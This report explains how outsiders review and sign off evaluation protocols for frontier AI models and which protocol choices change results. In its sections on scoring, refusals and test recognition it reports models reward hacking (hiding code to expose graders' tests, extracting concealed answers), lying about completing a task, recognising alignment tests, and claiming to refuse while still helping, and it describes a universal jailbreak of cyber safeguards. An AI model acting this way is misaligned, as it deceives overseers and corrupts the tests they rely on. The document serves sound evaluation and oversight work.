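# Independent review and sign-off of evaluation protocols for frontier AI systems

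## What is an evaluation protocol, and what does it mean to sign one off?

Independent review and sign-off of an evaluation protocol means that someone outside an AI company examines and approves the company's plan for testing a model before the company runs the test. This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than one year behind the best.

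Developers test frontier AI models before release because they cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do or how it will behave. The evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* look for two kinds of problem. A model that is very good at hacking or biology could help someone break into a company or build a weapon, so the developer may make it refuse such requests from the general public. A model may also lie or do things that nobody assigned to it, in which case the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. The developer usually goes through more than one round of testing and fixes before deciding whether to release the model.

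Many developers tie their tests to thresholds, which are levels of measured capability or risk at which a developer or a government has said it will act. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a procedure that its member developers typically follow in two stages. The company first measures whether the model crosses a capability threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With the release, the company often publishes a system card, a report on the model that includes evaluation results, though NPR found that these reports can give little detail about how the company reached those results.

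Third-party evaluators do some of this work. These are organisations outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's own tests. Some are private, such as METR and Apollo Research, and others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The parts of a protocol

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators, defines the evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". It covers decisions about which test items to use, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

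OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more detailed. OpenAI drew up its list for reports, which evaluators write afterwards, but they have to settle most of the items before they start:

- the claim that the test should support or refute;
- the tasks, and the skills or failures that they bring out;
- the tested system, meaning the exact model with its settings, tools, safeguards and harness (the software around the model that supplies prompts, keeps its memory and lets it retry);
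- the budget of attempts, time, money and tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes;
- the elicitation, or effort to draw out the strongest performance of which the model is capable;
- the validity checks, by which evaluators look for misleading scores, such as points that a model earned through a shortcut.

Neither list includes a rule for interpreting the result. A protocol is incomplete until someone has decided which score would count as crossing the threshold. The International Network expressly leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide. That is understandable in general guidance, since the right pass mark depends on the claim, but it leaves open the part of the plan that a developer under deadline pressure has most reason to settle late.

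Evaluation protocols also have no standard template. Carro, Burnell and colleagues observe in *PREP-Eval* that AI evaluation has no generally established protocol beyond the practices of frontier developers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from the US standards institute NIST, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

### One test, from claim to release

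Suppose a developer has promised to add special safeguards before releasing any model that can break into a small company's computer network by itself. That capability is the threshold. The developer believes its new model is below the threshold.

1. Claim. The developer's safety team writes down what it wants to establish: without human help, this model cannot reliably break into a small office network.
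2. Protocol. The team builds ten simulated networks and hides a file in each. The model gets a command line, ordinary hacking tools and five attempts per network, with its refusals switched off. A network counts as solved if the model retrieves the file at least once. Two people will read the record of every success and strike out any that the model owed to a shortcut. Three solved networks or more mean that the model has reached the threshold.
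3. Run. Engineers set the model going on all fifty attempts and keep complete logs.
4. Scoring. The model retrieves the file on three networks. On one of them, the two readers discover, a colleague who built the simulation had left the administrator's password in a text file, and the model simply read it. They strike that success out, and two remain.
5. Interpretation. Two is fewer than three, so the team concludes that the model is below the threshold.
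6. Acceptance decision. A committee of executives considers the score together with other evidence, such as the opinions of security experts and the plans for who will have access, and approves the release.
7. Release. Customers get the model. The system card gives the cyber result as two networks out of ten, below the threshold.

Whether the model reached the threshold depends on whether a solution that used the password counts. The team could defend excluding it, because a builder's mistake had made the network easier than intended. A security expert could object that real companies also leave passwords lying about, and that an attacker who finds one has still got in. By that reasoning, the model solved three networks and reached the threshold. Both positions are reasonable, and the protocol does not define a shortcut, so it cannot be used to choose between them. The people who wanted to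 release the model therefore made the choice themselves, after seeing that the result depended on it. A different harness, budget or scoring rule could have changed the count just as easily.

The acceptance decision is separate from the interpretation. It is the decision, based on the test results and other evidence, that the developer may train a model further, use it internally or release it. A score alone does not determine that decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, even after a model has crossed a threshold, developers weigh the remaining risk against the deployment setting and the wider risk landscape. In the example, the committee could have kept its promise whether it held the model back at two networks or released it at three with added safeguards.

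### Four places for an outsider

An outsider can take part in this process by commenting on the protocol, approving it before the run, running a separate test, or reviewing the finished work.

Comment burdens the developer least. The outsider reads the plan and perhaps asks what counts as a shortcut, and the developer decides what to do in response. The Frontier Model Forum calls this methodology review and considers it most valuable early, while the designs can still change. It also notes that a reviewer who works from documents cannot catch errors that arise only when the test runs. Nobody reading the plan in the example would have found the forgotten password file, though a careful reader might well have asked for a rule about passwords that the model happens to find.

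OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss in 2025 is an example of outside comment on a protocol. Before releasing the model, which anyone could download and modify, the company trained it further towards harmful uses to measure how dangerous malicious users could make it. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could have repeated that work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. This was serious review, but OpenAI decided what to adopt and, by its own account, asked the assessors for recommendations rather than approval.

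Sign-off is a recorded approval of a protocol by a named party, given before anyone runs the test. It is joint when the developer and an outsider both give it. The closest term in official guidance is "preregistration", which the International Network's glossary describes as documenting, reviewing, iterating and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the evaluator starts to set up the model for testing. The entry doesn't specify who should approve them, so an evaluator whose own manager approved the plan would seem to satisfy it.

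Pre-registration in the more usual sense requires less, since a team can do it without anyone else's consent. Carro and colleagues want evaluators to record their plan in advance and justify any later departure from it, so that readers can tell whether the reported results match what the evaluators set out to do. They point out that most jurisdictions go further in medicine and require regulators to approve a clinical trial's plan beforehand.

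Someone who signs off the invented protocol agrees that ten networks, five attempts and a pass mark of three are a fair way to check the claim. They have not agreed that the claim is true or that the developer should release the model. People in the industry also use "sign-off" for the later approval to release a model. Brundage and colleagues use it in this sense when they warn of pressure on safety teams to give "premature sign-off" so that the company can meet its deployment timelines.

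Sign-off also has to allow for changes to the protocol. Evaluators often adjust prompts over several rounds to elicit what a model can do, and the International Network accepts this provided that they document each change and keep the items for the final score separate from those they practise on. A workable sign-off needs a rule about which changes must go back to whoever approved the plan, because freezing every prompt would produce bad tests and allowing any change would make the approval worth very little.

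In a separate test, the outsider writes its own protocol and leaves the developer's unchanged. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early versions of the model, and they applied their own methods to questions such as whether it could plan laboratory work or deceive its overseers. In the invented case, an outside team would build its own networks and set its own pass mark. Reaching the same conclusion as the developer would be good evidence for it, but if the results conflicted, nobody would have agreed beforehand which should count.

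Reviewing the finished work can mean rerunning the developer's tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. Such a reviewer could read the logs, find the password and dispute the score. METR did a similar review of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage. The weakness of this kind of review is that it happens after the developer has its result, and perhaps a release date, so a reviewer who thinks the test was the wrong one can only recommend another.

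Current practice relies mostly on separate tests and on review of finished work. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments dealt mainly with models' capabilities and, increasingly, their tendencies to misbehave, under confidential contracts drawn up case by case. They also found a few early reviews of companies' own risk reports. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often tested the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. This has begun to change. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements of 16 November 2026 under which four organisations will examine OpenAI's models during training and internal use.

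"External evaluation" therefore does not imply sign-off. When a system card names an outside evaluator, readers can infer that someone else tested the model or read the developer's work, but not that anyone outside the company approved the developer's own test or saw the plan for it. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published do require written approval, but it is the evaluators who must get it from the company before they publish.

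### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in this debate also often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification, which is narrower, means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which assures others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

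In the invented case, an outside team does an evaluation when it tests the model on the team's own networks. It does verification when it checks the logs to confirm that the developer tested the same version it later sold. An auditor would examine the whole process, including who sat on the committee and whether the company followed its own policy. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing in their full sense, with deep access to non-public information, does not yet exist for frontier AI. They do count METR's review of the Anthropic report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

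Sign-off happens before there is any result to verify. It covers one test, whereas an audit may cover a whole company. An auditor could later check that the sign-off took place and that the developer followed the approved plan.

### A better test or a different decision

The two arguments for outside review need separate evidence. The first is that review improves the test. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: developers have blind spots about the risks of their own systems, and they have a commercial interest in passing. The gpt-oss review is a small piece of evidence for this argument because OpenAI changed its procedure. However, the company is reporting on itself, and it does not show that the new procedure measured the danger more accurately.

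The second half is that the test changes what the developer does. Apollo Research has good reason to be hopeful about the new arrangements, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Brundage and colleagues offer some evidence that findings can matter, citing safety problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and that developers then fixed. But those institutes were testing models, so we can't infer from their success whether approving a protocol in advance would have helped.

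Whether review improves the test and whether the test changes the decision are separate questions, and the evidence should be checked for each. An outsider might persuade the invented developer to define a shortcut properly, but the committee might still release the model regardless of the count. The committee might also delay release because of a crude test that no outsider had ever seen.

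## Which choices in a protocol can change the result?

The forgotten password in the hypothetical network test changed the count by one. Similar choices in real evaluations have changed scores by tens of percentage points, and in one case multiplied an estimate more than twentyfold, with no change to the model. Anyone who signs off a protocol needs to know which settings can have effects this large and whether each one raises or lowers the score.

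### The claim and the harness

Most other choices depend on what the test is for. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three kinds of claim and matches each to a harness:

- Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance. The evaluator needs the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- Comparison: one model does better than another under the same conditions. Tasks, scoring and budget have to be identical for both, and the evaluator has to choose the harness, or a small set of harnesses, in advance.
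- Safeguard strength: the protections around a model withstand attack. The evaluator needs the strongest attack that the adversary in question could credibly mount, including any software that the attacker would build for it.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games, provides an unusually clear example of how much the harness can change a score. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

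The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model retains from earlier requests. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. When a conversation grows long, it condenses the earlier material (compaction) instead of dropping it.

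*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already described this effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI ran that test itself and had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the finding.

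The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but all fell between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. A reviewer who had seen only the Provider Adapter scores might reasonably have left the effort setting out of the protocol.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they serve different purposes. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with a competitor's model. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what is needed for deciding whether Astra has a dangerous capability, because customers can use the same features and the Standard score of 62.7% would understate what they could get out of the model.

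Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW, explains that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits making the same mistake in its launch coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is still very large, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

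OpenAI recommends that people who compare models rely on tests run with the settings from OpenAI's products. This is good advice for measuring what OpenAI's models can do, but weaker for comparisons across companies, because evaluators can't keep the harness the same for every model if it depends on one company's features. They can still compare each model in its own best setup, but under OpenAI's playbook the report should then label the result as a comparison of whole systems.

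In a test of safeguards, the harness is the attacker's software, and limits on it can change the result. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI says the experts used its coding agent, Codex, to build software that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there after the safeguards blocked a request. A protocol that allowed only hand-typed prompts would have supported a narrower claim about resistance to less determined attackers. But an evaluator who gives the attacker far more resources than any real adversary has will overstate the danger.

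The same test shows why a protocol has to identify the exact system being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 states that the attack took six hours of expert work to develop and that the company then updated its safeguards several times. But the version OpenAI supplied for retesting had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. AISI's finding therefore applies to a system that OpenAI changed before releasing the model.

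### The budget

A model working on a long task uses tokens at every step to reason, issue commands and read the results, and evaluators usually limit how many it can use. OpenAI reports that performance on one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the higher limit.

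AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled human would need for the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Under a fixed token limit, a model therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that safety thresholds concern. One of AISI's ranges, a simulated attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, including those that could complete it with more tokens.

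The token budget can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that evaluators expect the model to complete at a stated success rate. For the best current models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set its threshold at a full working day, the budget alone would have determined whether the model exceeded it.

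A token budget can also distort comparisons between models, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the cyber time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When its researchers later fitted the trend for the past year's models at 50 million tokens, it was about 60% steeper, so the measured rate of progress depended partly on the limit.

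On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

Reviewers can therefore check a result by raising the budget and seeing whether the score still rises. If it does, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's own tests of GPT-5.5 gave only a lower bound, even with limits of 50 million tokens for narrow tasks and 100 million for ranges. A developer needs more than a lower bound to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

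Evaluators can't raise the budget forever, so the protocol should justify where they stop. One sensible limit is the amount a realistic attacker could spend. To help compare results with that limit, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $2,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, so a 5% success rate does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

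### What counts as a success

Reward hacking means earning a high score by a shortcut, like the password in the invented network test. Its effects in real tests have been much larger. OpenAI reports that METR first measured a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting them.

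METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is the more instructive case because it includes results under three different scoring rules. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR measures the length of each task by how long skilled professionals take to do it. The model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

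METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

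Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. The threshold is invented, but the estimates come from METR.

| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below the threshold |
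| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above the threshold |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given | above the threshold |

The model, the tasks and the attempts are the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone decides the verdict.

Counting cheating attempts as failures gives credit only for work the model actually did, but the estimate may be too low because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding the attempts avoids guessing whether it could have, but this left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks and made the estimate extremely uncertain. Counting them as successes treats stealing an answer as equal to hours of engineering, which is a bad way to measure engineering. It is less unreasonable for a claim about hacking, because finding a flaw in the test environment is close to the skill in question.

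After settling the scoring rule, the developer would still have to decide which number to compare with the 40-hour threshold. METR's standard method gives an estimate far below 40 hours, but the interval reaches 40. The result would be borderline for a cautious developer who required the whole interval to lie below the threshold. A lenient developer might act only if the whole interval lay above the threshold, and then even the 71-hour estimate would not be enough, because its interval starts at 13 hours.

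A careful reviewer would have objected to this 40-hour threshold before anyone ran the test, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR does not consider any of its three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

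METR also believes that the harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. An engineer who adjusts a prompt to improve performance may therefore unintentionally change how many attempts fall under the scoring rule.

A protocol cannot list every forbidden shortcut, because models keep finding new ones. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed evidence on whether they cheat more often. The protocol therefore needs a general definition of cheating and a procedure for unforeseen cases. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual searches to find suspicious attempts, which several people then check.

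### Refusals

How a protocol scores refusals can change how models rank, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, evaluated pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens. The newer version scored 64.7% and refused only 0.1% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 refused 35% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. GPT-5.5 scores higher than both older models if the evaluator counts refusals as zero, but lower than both if the evaluator excludes refusals.

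Leaving refusals out is fair only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. For Opus 4 that is a big assumption, because the corrected score is based on less than a tenth of the test.

Some refusals also contained part of the answer. In a set of protein-design tasks, the GPT-5.5 version sometimes said it could not help, proposed a harmless alternative, and then did work that satisfied the original request. In one task it said this in every run and still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score excludes all of these runs, which removes some evidence of what the model can do. If an evaluator testing safeguards counted every refusal statement as a success, the result would overstate how well the safeguards work, because the model sometimes gave the help it said it could not give.

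For capability claims, evaluators can avoid much of the difficulty that refusals cause by testing a version that does not refuse. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one. For SecureBio, OpenAI only switched off its external filter for biological content. The model itself had also learned to refuse, so SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the protein-design tasks. The protocol should specify whether external filters are on and whether the model itself still refuses.

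### The tasks

Contamination inflates a score when test questions or close variants of them were in the model's training data, or when the model can look up the answers during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The playbook gives no estimate of how much contamination has changed any result. Outsiders would struggle to produce one, since they can rarely search a developer's training data.

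Broken tasks can push a score in either direction. A missing file or a wrong answer key makes a capable model fail, whereas an answer left in a project's edit history lets a weak one pass. Even prominent benchmarks such as SWE-bench and FrontierMath have contained faulty problems. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it changed or removed some because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and all of them changed somewhat. Without the new estimates, readers comparing models scored before and after the revision might have mistaken the effect of the task changes for a difference in ability.

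The choice of tasks can also change the result, even when every task is sound. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for covert action, which means misleading users or developers about something they would consider important. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo saw no deception on any of the other covert-action tasks, so without this one it would have had none to report in this category.

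This is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it claims to measure. "Covert action" is a broad label, so a few tasks will cover only part of it. A reviewer can at least ask which forms of covert action the tasks leave out.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual.

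Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, when given information that a high score might lead its developers to remove the capability or block its release. The model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly in these samples. However, in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, compared with 0% of the matching samples without the incentive to do badly. Some of the reasoning described the exercise as a sandbagging evaluation.

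This could mean that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag, or that it did well because it recognized that it was being tested. The contrast between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive itself revealed the test, which would be a flaw in the scenario that a reviewer might have caught by reading the protocol.

The high accuracy offers some reassurance. If the model got 99.6% right overall, it must also have answered correctly in almost all of the samples without signs of recognition, so its good behaviour did not depend on visible recognition. But it could still have depended on recognition that the samples don't show, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

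The problem affects models from more than one developer. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its evaluations, records sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had yet seen.

Nobody has a reliable way to remove evaluation awareness, so a protocol should include a way to measure it. The evaluators need access to the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI has given to METR and Apollo since GPT-5. They also need to decide beforehand how much evaluation awareness would make a reassuring result inconclusive. Otherwise a developer can describe a figure such as 52% as a complication and still present the result as reassuring.

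### The number of runs

A model's performance can vary between runs of the same test. Suppose a developer's threshold is completing a simulated attack in at least half of attempts. If two teams each run the test ten times, one might see three successes and report that the model is below the threshold, while the other sees six and reports that the model has crossed it.

A confidence interval shows how much these results really establish. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small numbers of runs, works as follows, where p is the observed success rate, n the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

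(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and from about 31% to 83% for six in ten. Both intervals include the 50% threshold, so neither team can tell whether the model is above or below it.

The two teams could have tested the same model. If its true success rate were 45%, it would succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of such tests, and six times or more in about 26%. With 100 runs and the same observed rates, the intervals would shrink to roughly 22–40% and 50–69% and no longer overlap. The first team could then safely report a rate below one half.

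Ten runs is a realistic number, because long tests are expensive. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate attack, AISI ran its three best-covered models ten times each with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. For several others it had only five runs above 10 million tokens. If a model fails all five runs, the Wilson interval for its success rate still extends to 43%, so five failures are weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

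Another reason to fix the number of runs in the protocol is that a team could otherwise stop when the count looks favourable, or run a few more attempts when it does not.

The protocol should also define what counts as success over several attempts. The invented network test required only one success in five tries. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, of succeeding at least once in five. The 83% figure is the relevant one if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 30% figure is if the attacker will be caught after the first failure.

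Repeating the same task can also show only so much, a limit the Wilson interval does not capture. METR found that, among tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the first two groups again would have revealed almost nothing new. To learn how a model does on such tasks in general, an evaluator needs more tasks as well as more runs.

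### What to fix and what to leave open

Much of this can be settled in advance. Before the scored run begins, the developer and the reviewer should fix:

- the claim, and the result that would count against it;
- the exact model and safeguards, and which later changes to them would require a new test;
- the tasks for the final score, and a separate set for practice;
- the harness and reasoning effort, which have to suit the claim;
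- the limits on tokens, time and money, and how to describe a score that is still rising at the limit;
- the number of runs, and whether success means succeeding on average or at least once;
- how to score cheating, refusals and broken tasks, and who decides doubtful cases;
- how to look for evaluation awareness, and how much of it would make the result inconclusive;
- the threshold, and whether to compare it with the estimate or with one end of the interval.

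Other parts have to stay flexible. METR, for example, often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. The team may refine the following if it records each change with the reason for it:

- prompts, tools and harness, as long as it does this on the practice tasks and stops before the scored run;
- faulty tasks and equipment, if it reruns every model that the fault affected;
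- the budget, upwards only, if the score is still rising, with the original score reported beside the new one;
- extra runs, reported separately from the planned ones;
- the list of known shortcuts, when the model finds one that nobody foresaw, with the score reported both with and without the affected attempts.

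## What shared standards exist, and what do they leave out?

Two evaluators could settle all of these choices in advance and still report different scores for the same model, without either making a mistake. Shared standards can prevent this, or at least let readers see why the scores differ. Governments, evaluators and standards bodies have written several, but none requires a developer to have an outsider approve its evaluation protocol. The standard backed by the most governments also leaves out most of the tests that release decisions rely on.

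### How two correct scores can differ

Suppose three evaluators receive the same logs, in which a model attempted ten tasks five times each. It solved four tasks on every attempt, solved three on two of the five attempts, and never solved the other three. One evaluator averages over all fifty attempts, finds 26 successes and reports 52%. Another counts a task as solved if the model managed it at least once, and reports 70%. The third requires success in a majority of attempts and reports 40%.

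All three counted correctly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists their methods among the ways to combine repeated attempts. It says the choice of method affects what the test measures, and asks evaluators to pick one that suits their purpose and document it.

Two evaluators can also report the same score and mean different things by it. According to the blog Future Ethics, NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the broader set of similar questions.

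A model that takes a 100-question test several times and always answers the same 70 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 70%. Running the test again would not change that figure. But if the questions are a random sample of their kind, the 95% Wilson interval for the model's generalized accuracy across all such questions runs from about 60% to 78%. A different sample of 100 questions could have produced an equally valid result of 65% or 75%.

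According to ExecutiveGov, NIST notes that the two measures may need different calculations. In AI 800-3, NIST's researchers analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that separates how hard each question is from how inconsistently an AI model answers it. They found that this method quantified uncertainty more efficiently than the simpler calculations many evaluators use. That advantage depends on specifying the statistical model correctly, which reviewers would also need to check.

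The model itself may also differ between tests, even under the same name. The International Network warns that a model's capabilities can differ materially between the companies that host it. One host may accept less text at a time, or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Even on one host, answers can vary between runs when the evaluator has set the model's randomness to zero.

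These problems grow with the scope of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that results can vary for more reasons when a test covers a full system instead of a model, and for more still when it covers several interacting agents. Scores are therefore hardest to compare for the kind of system developers are now releasing.

### What a measurement standard would have to fix

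To make two scores comparable, a standard would have to fix what the score estimates, the test conditions, how attempts are turned into a score, and how uncertainty is calculated. Where it can't fix one of these, it can require evaluators to report what they did, so that readers can at least work out why the scores differ.

Test conditions are the hardest part of a protocol to standardize, because identical conditions can be unfair. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another and reveal little about what it can do. The International Network therefore says that evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts and settings if they want to know what each model can do at its best.

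This division is sensible, but two teams that each try to get the best out of a model may differ in skill, time and money, and their scores may partly reflect those differences. A standard would have to specify how much effort is enough, or at least require each team to report how much it put in.

### Guidance on designing and running tests

In the United States, the main document is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote it for voluntary adoption and published it as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March 2026. The International Network's July 2026 guide still cites that draft.

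The draft focuses on measuring what models can do. In comments on it, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough. A model that always solves the same half of its tasks has the same average score as one that solves every task half the time, but the two would be very different to a user or an attacker.

The International Network completed its first guide on best practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guide builds on the NIST draft and adds advice for third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the aim is to make evaluations easier to compare by having institutes with leading expertise agree on methods.

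Some of the advice is quite specific. Evaluators who adjust prompts to draw out a model's abilities should divide their test items into three separate sets:

- 2 to 5 items for looking at how the model behaves;
- 70–80% of the items for trying out prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody should look at while the adjustments continue.

The Network calls a failure to keep the final items separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But the split leaves fewer items for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 items, an evaluator might keep 50 for the final score. A score of 70% on those 50 has a Wilson interval of about 56% to 81%, compared with 63% to 76% for the same score on all 200. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a reviewer should ask whether the remaining items are enough to tell if a model is above or below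 the threshold.

The guide also warns that automatic scoring can distort a test from the start, because evaluators may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can easily score. They should decide explicitly whether to automate and, if they do, compare a sample of the automatic scores with human judgements.

The guide is not binding, although it notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. The closest the guide comes to addressing approval is its glossary entry on pre-registration, which does not name an approver.

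### What the Network's guide leaves out

The guide covers automated tests that already exist. It does not cover how to build a new test, and it excludes:

- agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task;
- safeguard tests, in which people try to break through a model's protections;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, for instance to deceive its users;
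- human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, an internet search;
- expert assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level;
- open-world evaluations, which the Network calls an emerging field;
- the interpretation of results.

Most of the evidence about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from tests on this list. METR's time horizons and AISI's results on simulated networks came from agentic tests, AISI's universal jailbreak came from a safeguard test, and Apollo Research's findings on deception and sandbagging came from propensity tests. SecureBio's questions about laboratory knowledge are closer to what the guide covers, but only an uplift study can show whether a novice with the model's help would succeed in a laboratory.

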